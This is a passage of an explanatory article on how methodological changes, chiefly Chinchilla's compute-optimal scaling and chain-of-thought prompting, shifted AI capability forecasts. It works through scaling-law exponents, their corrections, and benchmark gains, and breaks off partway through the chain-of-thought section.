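# How new AI methods upset capability forecasts: Chinchilla, chain-of-thought, o1 and DeepSeek-V3

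## What a capability forecast assumes about method

A capability forecast is an estimate of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at a later date, or once developers have spent more on them. Companies use these forecasts to plan products and safeguards, and legislators use them to decide which future systems will need rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on rules for the most capable models, calls research into predicting capabilities a "crucial enabler" of well-aimed policy.

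Most numerical forecasts are based on something that grows regularly, usually the amount of computation that goes into a model. The outcome also depends on method, which is everything else about how people build and use a model, including architecture, data mix, training procedure, prompting and tools. A forecaster therefore has to make assumptions about method, stated or not, and several well-known upsets in the field came when such an assumption stopped being true.

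### Terms

Nearly all the systems in question are large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word. A model's size is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contains, often many billions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust the parameters, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

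Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this stage in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pretraining loss is the model's average penalty per token on text it has not seen. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model faces at each step, 2 in this case. Laboratories often report log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss.

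Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, although models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants during that stage. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Inference compute, which forecasters count separately from training compute, grows with the length and number of the model's attempts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks.

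### From budget to ability

A forecaster who starts with a budget has to convert it into compute, compute into loss, loss into benchmark score, and benchmark score into real ability before the forecast describes anything a customer or regulator would recognise.

Method matters least when a forecast converts money into compute, because that conversion depends mostly on the price of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, while training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year. Compute per dollar has therefore grown about 40% a year, close to the 49% a year by which chips' performance per dollar has risen since 2023. The conversion can still mislead anyone who uses the cost of one training run to estimate a laboratory's total spending.

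Forecasters' best curves relate compute to loss, but these curves also rest on their strictest assumption, that the method stays the same. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to compute, model size and data. In the simplest version, loss falls as a power of compute, L = a · C^(−b), which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The fit is good across a wide range of training runs, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), but a and b are specific to one method. In the lecture slides *Scaling laws for LLMs*, Iyyer (2024) asks students whether they would use one graphics processor for one day to train a model of 5 million parameters on 100 books, one of 500 million on a single book, or one of 100,000 on 5,000 books. All three options use the same compute but reach different losses. At the frontier, the differences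 between methods are large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's figures, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is under a fifth of Grok 4's compute, yet some of those models still advanced the frontier.

Converting loss into benchmark scores is less reliable. Even when nothing else changes, loss is an unreliable guide to performance on any individual task, as *Frontier AI Regulation* warned in 2023. The conversion also assumes that post-training, prompting and inference compute stay fixed, which they rarely do. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

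In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress happens at this link. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's ECI score from its release date and its loss before post-training. At equal loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving overall. A forecaster who knew every model's loss in advance but assumed a fixed conversion from loss to score would therefore have missed about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the proportion carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

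The last conversion, from score to real ability, depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training people use to get a model to show what it can do. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems on which automatic tests decide whether an AI agent's code change passes. In March 2026 researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes. METR wrote in its *Notes* summary that a naive reading of the score may overstate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". With better elicitation, the same score could correspond to more real ability.

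### Three ways of forecasting

To project from a scaling law, forecasters train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to a scale at which nobody has yet trained a model. This assumes that the method stays fixed. They often fit such laws to only three to five models from one family, according to *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), and the predictions hold only for the way that family was scaled up.

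Projecting a benchmark score directly from compute is also difficult because small models score near zero on hard tests, which leaves no trend to project. To get around this, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave weak models graded amounts of help, for instance by blending in a stronger model's predictions, and fitted one curve to accuracy across both model scale and amount of help. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, they fitted the curve to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP and then forecast the accuracy of a model trained with a thousand times more. The forecast came within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%, while a standard scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. The method improves forecasts within a family of models that differ only in scale. A 10²³ FLOP model trained in another way lies on a different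 curve, and hints given to the old family's small models provide no information about it.

A forecast that extrapolates a trend over time plots results against dates and leaves out the inputs. The best ECI score, for example, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and a forecaster can extend that line. The line already includes the improvements in method made over that period, so extending it assumes that methods will keep improving at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* presents this sort of extension as a "naive forecast" and estimates that, at the rate it assumes, developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. A new method that brings a typical improvement at about the usual time doesn't upset such a forecast.

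A lasting change in a trend's slope breaks an extrapolation. Epoch AI compares the gain of 14 ECI points a year since September 2024 with 6 for non-reasoning models. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is cautious about the cause, because growth in inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. One of the four metrics in that analysis showed no acceleration.

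The trend in pretraining loss may now be breaking too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that, but notes OpenAI's admission that it measured on a small amount of text. METR's risk assessments openly state the assumption that trends will continue. In its report on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that six more months of development would pose low risk "if trends hold", but added that it could not rule out a break from, for example, an algorithmic breakthrough.

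The remaining kind of forecast is human judgement, in which people give a date, a number or a probability, alone or in surveys, panels and betting markets. This procedure doesn't hold method or its rate of change fixed. Forecasters can allow for techniques that don't exist yet, but the allowance is hard to inspect, and two people who name the same year may have made opposite assumptions about method. Lorica reports Pachocki's view that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, a judgement about method that could not have come from fitting a curve to past training runs.

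### What a fourfold gain does to a date

Take a forecaster who holds method fixed and expects some level of ability once training compute reaches an amount C*. If compute starts at C₀ and grows 5 times a year, that happens after ln(C*/C₀) / ln 5 years. Now a new method appears with a compute-equivalent gain of 4, meaning that the old method would need four times the training compute to match it (a figure that analysts can read off a fitted scaling law, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains). The same level needs only C*/4, and its date moves forward by

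ln 4 / ln 5 = 1.386 / 1.609 ≈ 0.86 years,

or about ten months. C* and C₀ have dropped out, so every level on the forecast arrives ten months early, provided the gain is the same at every scale. The result is easy to check against Epoch AI's doubling time of 5.2 months, since a factor of 4 is two doublings. It is moderately sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that rate runs from 4 to 6 times a year, which gives a shift of between twelve months and a little over nine.

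The shift is smaller for someone who extrapolates a trend. If they already expect the compute needed to fall sixfold each year, a fourfold gain equals about nine months of expected improvement (ln 4 / ln 6 ≈ 0.77 years). If the gain is part of that improvement, the forecast date does not move. If it comes on top of the trend, the date moves by about five months (ln 4 / ln 30 ≈ 0.41 years), because compute and method together already gave a 30-fold gain each year. The same invention can therefore make a forecast wrong by ten months, five months or not at all.

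### When an outcome is a surprise

Ten months may or may not be a surprise, because a forecasting surprise is a measurable outcome far in the tail of a probability distribution that a forecaster recorded beforehand. If F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, the surprise is larger when the smaller of F(x) and 1 − F(x) is closer to zero. Where the tail begins is a convention. With cut-offs at the 5th and 95th percentiles, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is surprised one time in ten, so a single surprise is weak evidence of a bad forecast. A run of surprises on the same side is much stronger evidence, though weaker than it looks if the forecasts share an assumption and fail together.

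Suppose a forecaster's median date for some benchmark score is mid-2028, with a 90% range from January 2027 to January 2030. If the score arrives ten months before the median, it falls well inside that range. A colleague with the same median but a 90% range of six months either side would be surprised.

Excitement about a release is a poor proxy for whether it upset a forecast. A release can fill the newspapers and move share prices even if its results fall near the middle of every recorded forecast distribution. A large miss by a point estimate isn't enough to establish an upset either. The standard scaling law's prediction for GSM8K was 13 points too low, but it had no stated range, so nobody can say how improbable the true value was supposed to be.

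Some results had no numerical forecast. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If Yudkowsky is right, the appearance of those capabilities at those levels, however startling, cannot count as a forecasting surprise, because no forecast had assigned it a probability.

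### Four episodes

Four changes of method challenged these assumptions. In January 2022, researchers at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which raised the scores of existing models by getting them to write out intermediate steps before answering. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with Chinchilla that developers had been training models too large for the amount of text they used. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, so its results depended on inference compute as well as training compute. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and reported a training cost so low that, in early 2025, many readers thought it refuted forecasts based on ever larger budgets.

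## Chinchilla and the best split between model size and training data

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can spend it on a larger model or on more text, and Chinchilla changed the accepted view of how to divide it. The trade-off comes from how the cost adds up. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens therefore costs about

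C ≈ 6ND

operations, so at a fixed C anyone who doubles the model has to halve the text.

The compute-optimal allocation is the split that gives the lowest pretraining loss for a given C. N*(C) is the value of N that minimises L(N, C/(6N)), and D* is the amount of text the budget then allows, C/(6N*). A very small model lacks the capacity to fit the patterns in its text, and a very large one gets too little text to set its parameters well, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. Searching for that minimum at full scale is too expensive, since a developer usually gets to train a model only once at that scale. Researchers instead search with small models and extrapolate along power laws, N* ∝ C^a and D* ∝ C^(1−a), and the dispute was about the value of a. The exponents add up to one because N times D is proportional to C.

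### Two rules for a bigger budget

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated a at 0.73, using models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. They concluded that a growing budget should go mostly into model size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated a at about 0.5, which means that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

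Under Kaplan's rule, ten times the compute should go towards a model 10^0.73 ≈ 5.4 times larger, trained on 10^0.27 ≈ 1.9 times as much text. Under Hoffmann's, model size and text should each grow by a factor of 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 155 times larger trained on 6.5 times the text, while Hoffmann's gives a model 32 times larger trained on 32 times the text. The ratio of tokens to parameters falls almost threefold with every tenfold increase in compute under Kaplan's rule, but stays at around 20 under Hoffmann's.

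### DeepMind's experiments

Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split between model size and training data in three ways.

For the training-curve estimate they trained each size of model on four schedules of different length. Then they went through 1,500 levels of compute and noted which run had the lowest loss at each. This gave a = 0.50. For the fixed-budget estimate they chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. Loss plotted against size makes a valley, and they fitted a parabola to it and took the bottom. This gave a = 0.49. For the formula estimate they fitted a single equation to the final losses of all these runs:

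L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The A term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the B term is the extra loss from limited training text. Minimising the total loss for a fixed amount of compute, C = 6ND, gives a = β/(α + β), which came to 0.46.

Hoffmann's team also compared the two recommendations directly at small scale. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's formula recommends about 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's training-curve estimate about 2.9 billion. They trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

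At the scale of commercial models the recommendations diverged much further. Gopher, DeepMind's largest language model, had 280 billion parameters. For the same compute Hoffmann's three estimates pointed to between 40 and 70 billion. Other companies had made the same choice as DeepMind, as the paper's list of the five largest dense models shows (a dense model uses all of its parameters on every token):

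| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

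Model size had tripled between GPT-3 and MT-NLG while the training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens. Developers were not following Kaplan's formula exactly. Applied to Gopher's budget the way Hoffmann and colleagues applied it at 10²¹ FLOP, the formula recommends something like 480 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, so DeepMind had already chosen a smaller model than it called for. But developers were still moving in the direction the formula recommended. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reaches the same view from the ratios of GPT-3 and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which were 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter.

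### Chinchilla against Gopher

To test the prediction, DeepMind spent roughly Gopher's compute on a model a quarter of the size and more than four times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues then gave both models the same tests:

| Benchmark | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 assorted tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
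| Natural Questions, five examples given | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. It is also cheaper to run because it has a quarter as many parameters.

The comparison is slightly muddied by other differences. Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), a higher-precision copy of its parameters, a modified tokenizer and a slightly different mix of text. In a side experiment on a 680-million-parameter model, the optimizer and precision changes alone gave a visible improvement. Chinchilla's training text was also four times as large and so more likely to include test material, which led Hoffmann and colleagues to put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench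 than on raw prediction scores. Some of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU therefore came from changes other than the split between model size and data, but two large runs are too few to show how much. The small comparison at 10²¹ FLOP, in which the other settings were equal, still supports the direction of the result.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference from Kaplan's result to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters, and developers usually raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until the run ends. Kaplan's team gave every model the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and measured losses partway through. At that point a run has not reached the low rates at which loss improves most, so training on less text looked worse than it would have with a schedule matched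 to the shorter run.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* with over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, using models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began with Kaplan's settings and corrected them one at a time. Their starting point is comparable to the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan's team measured before adjusting for oversized batches, an adjustment that lowered it to 0.73.

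| Settings, each row adding to the last | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and optimizer by model size; constant rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The biggest step concerns how Kaplan's team counted model size and compute. They left out a model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This layer accounts for about 10% of the compute in a large model and about 90% in the smallest. Because the omitted share shrinks steadily as models grow, leaving it out changes the slope of the fitted line.

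The warmup skewed the results in a different way. It lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. For small models on small compute budgets, the best amount of text was below or not much above that, so these models had to train on more text than was optimal to finish the warmup. This made the best amount of text look too high at small budgets, so it seemed to grow very slowly with compute, and the best model size very fast. Porian and colleagues fixed this by making the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of model parameters. The large batches caused a related problem. Each held half a million tokens, so a small model trained on the best amount of text took only a few hundred steps.

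Hoffmann's own explanation, learning-rate decay, accounts for the least. Matching the decay to each run moved the exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and in the end a constant learning rate reproduced a value of 0.50. Decay lowers the loss but has little effect on the best split.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and simulated training runs at Kaplan's model sizes, leaving out the embedding parameters (the table that links tokens to the model's internal state) as Kaplan had. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. In a set of tiny real models, they got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Porian's team considers this a partial explanation, because it reproduces Kaplan's adjusted 0.73 but doesn't account for the warmup problem behind the original 0.88. The two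 groups worked independently and agree that the miscounting mattered, that the schedule's decay did not, and that the errors were confined to small models. That last point also limits Porian's study, because its runs were far smaller than Hoffmann's and the errors it corrects mostly fade as models grow.

### Corrections to the Chinchilla law

Hoffmann's result has needed repairs too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the formula. The original fit turned out to be faulty. It implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods implied about 20 and DeepMind had trained Chinchilla at 20. It also came with a range for a of 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that would take around 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed the cause: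 the fitting program had averaged errors where it should have summed them, and so stopped before it had found the best values. Rounding in the printed constants made things worse. The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which gives a = 0.51 and an optimum near 20 tokens per parameter. The correction removed the disagreement among Hoffmann's three methods, so the headline result came out stronger.

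With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss includes a penalty of 0.050 for finite size and 0.132 for finite text. For Chinchilla, the penalties are 0.082 and 0.075. DeepMind had made Gopher too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The predicted total loss falls only from 2.000 for Gopher to 1.974 for Chinchilla, but only the part above 1.817 can be reduced, and that part is 14% smaller for Chinchilla.

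Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the model sizes in Hoffmann's table differ by as much as 15.2% from the sizes a standard formula gives for the same architectures. They refitted the law under three interpretations of the sizes and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. They then deliberately distorted the sizes to test the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the optimal ratio but kept it constant across compute budgets, while adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the ratio change with compute. Kaplan's team made roughly this additive error in 2020 when it left out the embeddings, so the study helps explain why a modest miscount had such a large effect.

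*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies an error in the fixed-budget method, which DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon have all used. The curve of loss against model size is not quite a parabola, so fitting one misplaces the minimum, especially when the tested sizes are widely spread or off-centre. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, the method calls for about 60% more text than a direct fit of the formula does. At the budget of the 405-billion-parameter model, that would waste 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The waste is much smaller than the error in text because the loss curve is nearly flat around its minimum.

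In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) question the formula. Because it adds a term for size to a term for text, it implies that the benefit of more text doesn't depend on how large the model is. In 404 earlier runs, they found that increasing both together helps more than the formula predicts. Their replacement raises the sum of the two terms to a power k. On their own grid of runs, it cut the average error on the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7%. When the two formulas are extrapolated to frontier budgets, their best ratios of text to size differ by a factor of up to 100, so the ratio of 20 is well established for models like those Hoffmann's team trained but much less so for far larger ones.

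### The forecasts that changed

Anyone extrapolating the growth in model size from 2020 and 2021 expected dense trillion-parameter models soon. Nvidia had discussed training one on only 450 billion tokens. In Hoffmann's table, the best amount of text for a model that size is 21.2 trillion tokens, 47 times as much, and training it would take 221 times the compute used for Gopher. Even a 520-billion-parameter model would make sense only with about 60 times Gopher's compute.

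Forecasts of data needs changed just as sharply. Hoffmann et al. estimated that training text had to triple for each tenfold rise in compute, starting from nearly five times the amount developers typically used. Text had previously looked like a minor input that needed only to double.

After Chinchilla, a developer could expect a lower loss at a given budget, but less improvement from adding compute. Kaplan's law had no floor and implied that loss would fall about 11% for every tenfold increase in compute. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, only the part of the loss above 1.817 shrinks, by about a third per tenfold increase, so ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower total loss by under 3%. Kaplan's team had said that its trend must eventually level off, but a forecaster who extended the straight line would have missed this. Pearce and Song attribute the difference in slope to the missing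 floor and the same miscounting at small scale.

In 2022 one commentator concluded from Hoffmann's table that, apart from special cases, language models would not get any larger for at least a few years, until chips became perhaps ten times cheaper and some company decided to spend ten times more. This prediction held up fairly well for dense models. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, appeared within weeks of the Chinchilla paper, too soon to reflect it. Two years later, Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, fewer than MT-NLG had in 2021.

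The commentator didn't say how long the wait for compute would be, but it was short. Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 66 times Gopher's training compute, so the condition for a model of over 500 billion parameters was met by 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 900 times Gopher's compute. That is well beyond the point where a trillion parameters becomes optimal in Hoffmann's table, although the table covers only pretraining. Parameter counts had also become a poor way to compare models, because mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, had passed a trillion before Chinchilla came out.

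Developers also did not keep to the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which minimises training loss but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A small model costs less per answer, so a developer who expects many users will accept a higher training cost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, a training run like that uses five or six times the compute that the optimal split would need to reach the same loss, although the formula is least reliable for splits this lopsided. Czech and colleagues report that developers now routinely overtrain small and medium models like this, while the largest model in a family often stays close to the optimum.

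### How large a surprise

Chinchilla overturned a rule that the whole industry was using, but the compute-equivalent gain was modest. *Algorithmic progress in language models* calculates how much compute Hoffmann's split needs to match the lowest loss available under Kaplan's split. Switching to the better split was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times at the scale of PaLM. The gain grows with scale because the two rules diverge, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that it stays below 10 times across much of the range in use. Gopher did not fully follow Kaplan's rule, so it wasted less compute. By the corrected formula, a model with the best split could match Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

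When compute grows fivefold a year, a gain equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute lets a laboratory reach a given loss four to ten months earlier. That is worth a great deal of money to the laboratory but would upset few forecasts of when a capability will arrive.

In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for coming years. Hoffmann and colleagues printed the average predictions beside their own results: 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, passing the June 2023 forecast fifteen months early. Part of that error was unrelated to the split between model size and data, since Gopher, which used the older split, had already passed the June 2022 forecast with 60.0%. Chinchilla's improvements, including the better split, added the other 7.6 points. The published forecasts are averages without their spread, so they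 don't show how unlikely any forecaster thought such a high score was.

Fewer forecasts of the split itself are on record. Kaplan's team published its exponents as point values, and no one seems to have published a probability that the true exponent was near 0.5. The 2020 paper did contain warnings. It noted that a 2017 study had found that data should grow faster than model size, the opposite of its own result. It also estimated that its laws would fail at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (9 × 10²³ FLOP), give or take a factor of ten. Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with close to that much compute. But Kaplan's team expected the laws to fail because data would grow too slowly to support the predicted loss, and did not suspect its warmup or parameter count.

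### How the error lasted

The mistake lasted two years, partly because developers didn't know of a better split. They also used the rule to choose the sizes of large models, so none of those models tested a very different split. Loss kept falling as models grew, which seemed to confirm the rule, but it would have fallen faster with a better split.

Porian's checks took little compute. Each set of runs used at most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a two-thousandth of Chinchilla's budget. Researchers had to tune the small models more carefully, because tuning errors at the bottom of the range distorted the slope used to extrapolate to the top. A forecaster who had simply refitted Kaplan's line to more runs of the same kind would have got the same exponent with a narrower error bar.

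The same weakness remains common in published scaling laws. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests whether 24 published designs cover a wide enough range of ratios of training text to model size to support extrapolation. Thirteen fail, and three more trained every model at a single ratio, which can't show where the best ratio lies. Some of these laws are used to support claims about how much a new optimizer or architecture helps, and a forecast that takes its slope from one of them will include any tuning error in the small runs.

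## Chain-of-thought prompting and abilities a test does not draw out

Chinchilla changed how good a model developers could train with a given budget. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the scores of models that were already trained, so it upset a later step in forecasting, the conversion of pretraining loss into a benchmark score. Every such score depends on elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and the score it could reach with better prompting, tools or extra training. Researchers can only establish a minimum size for this gap, because someone may later find a better prompt.

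### One problem, two prompts

In 2021 the usual way to test a large model was few-shot prompting: the tester puts a handful of solved examples in front of a new question, and the model continues the text with an answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept this set-up and changed only how the examples answer their questions. Their illustration, slightly shortened, has an example about tennis balls and a new question about apples:

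| | Plain prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | Roger starts with 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many has it now? | The same |
| Model's answer | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. |

The difference arises because a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A model that has to answer immediately must do the subtraction and the addition in a single pass. If it first writes that 23 − 20 is 3, it gets another pass for every token it writes, and later passes can read the 3 in the text.

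Nye, Andreassen and colleagues had given this explanation a few weeks earlier in *Show Your Work* (2021), for models that they trained or prompted to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering. They added that a model can write for longer on harder problems, and that writing down a definite digit stops small errors from building up inside the network.

Wei's team tested rival explanations for why chain-of-thought prompting helps. To see whether extra computation was enough, they prompted models to write a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. Accuracy was about the same as with the plain prompt. It was also about the same when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, which counts against the idea that the steps merely call up relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped on problems with one or two steps but did little on GSM8K, whose questions are harder to turn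 directly into an equation. The gains seem to come from writing intermediate results in words before the answer. However, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that neither scratchpads nor chains of thought test whether each step follows from the one before.

### Scratchpads

Nye's team began with addition. To add 29 and 57, a model using the scratchpad writes 6 and carries 1, then writes 8 and carries 0, and then gives 86. The team fine-tuned models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters, training them further on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten digits. Models that answered directly failed the longer sums completely at every size, while models with a scratchpad did better the larger they were.

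The other tasks were evaluating polynomials and predicting what a short Python program outputs:

| Task | Set-up | Direct answer | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | 137 billion parameters, four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Synthetic Python programs | 137 billion parameters, three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
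| Synthetic Python programs | 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5% depends on a change Nye's team made to the scoring rule. In the last line of its working, the model kept the program's own variable name where the test expected the word "output", so its accuracy under the original rule was roughly zero. A tester who hadn't read the transcripts would have recorded that the model couldn't do the task.

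With only 374 training tasks, the scratchpad model did worse on human-written programs than the model that answered directly, scoring 5% against 10%. It did better only after Nye's team added more training data, including programs the model itself had generated. In 2021 it was reasonable to see written steps as a training technique for algorithmic tasks that was somewhat sensitive to the training data.

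### The same models with new prompts

Wei and colleagues' method required no further training of the models. They wrote eight worked examples by hand and put them before the questions in four of their five sets of mathematical word problems. They tested five families of models, including GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. In the best-known result, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%, slightly above the 55% scored by a GPT-3 model that had been fine-tuned for the benchmark and paired with a second model to check its answers.

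The gain didn't depend much on who wrote the examples. Two more members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight questions, and every version beat the plain prompt by a wide margin. Of 50 correct answers by the largest LaMDA model, 48 followed from valid reasoning. Of 50 wrong answers, 23 came from reasoning that was almost right, with a slip in arithmetic or one missing step.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples altogether. They added one sentence, "Let's think step by step", after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. Their comparison on GSM8K covers text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and the largest PaLM:

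| Prompt | text-davinci-002 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Question plus "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 48.7% | 56.9% |
| Eight examples with worked steps, most common of many answers | – | 74.4% |

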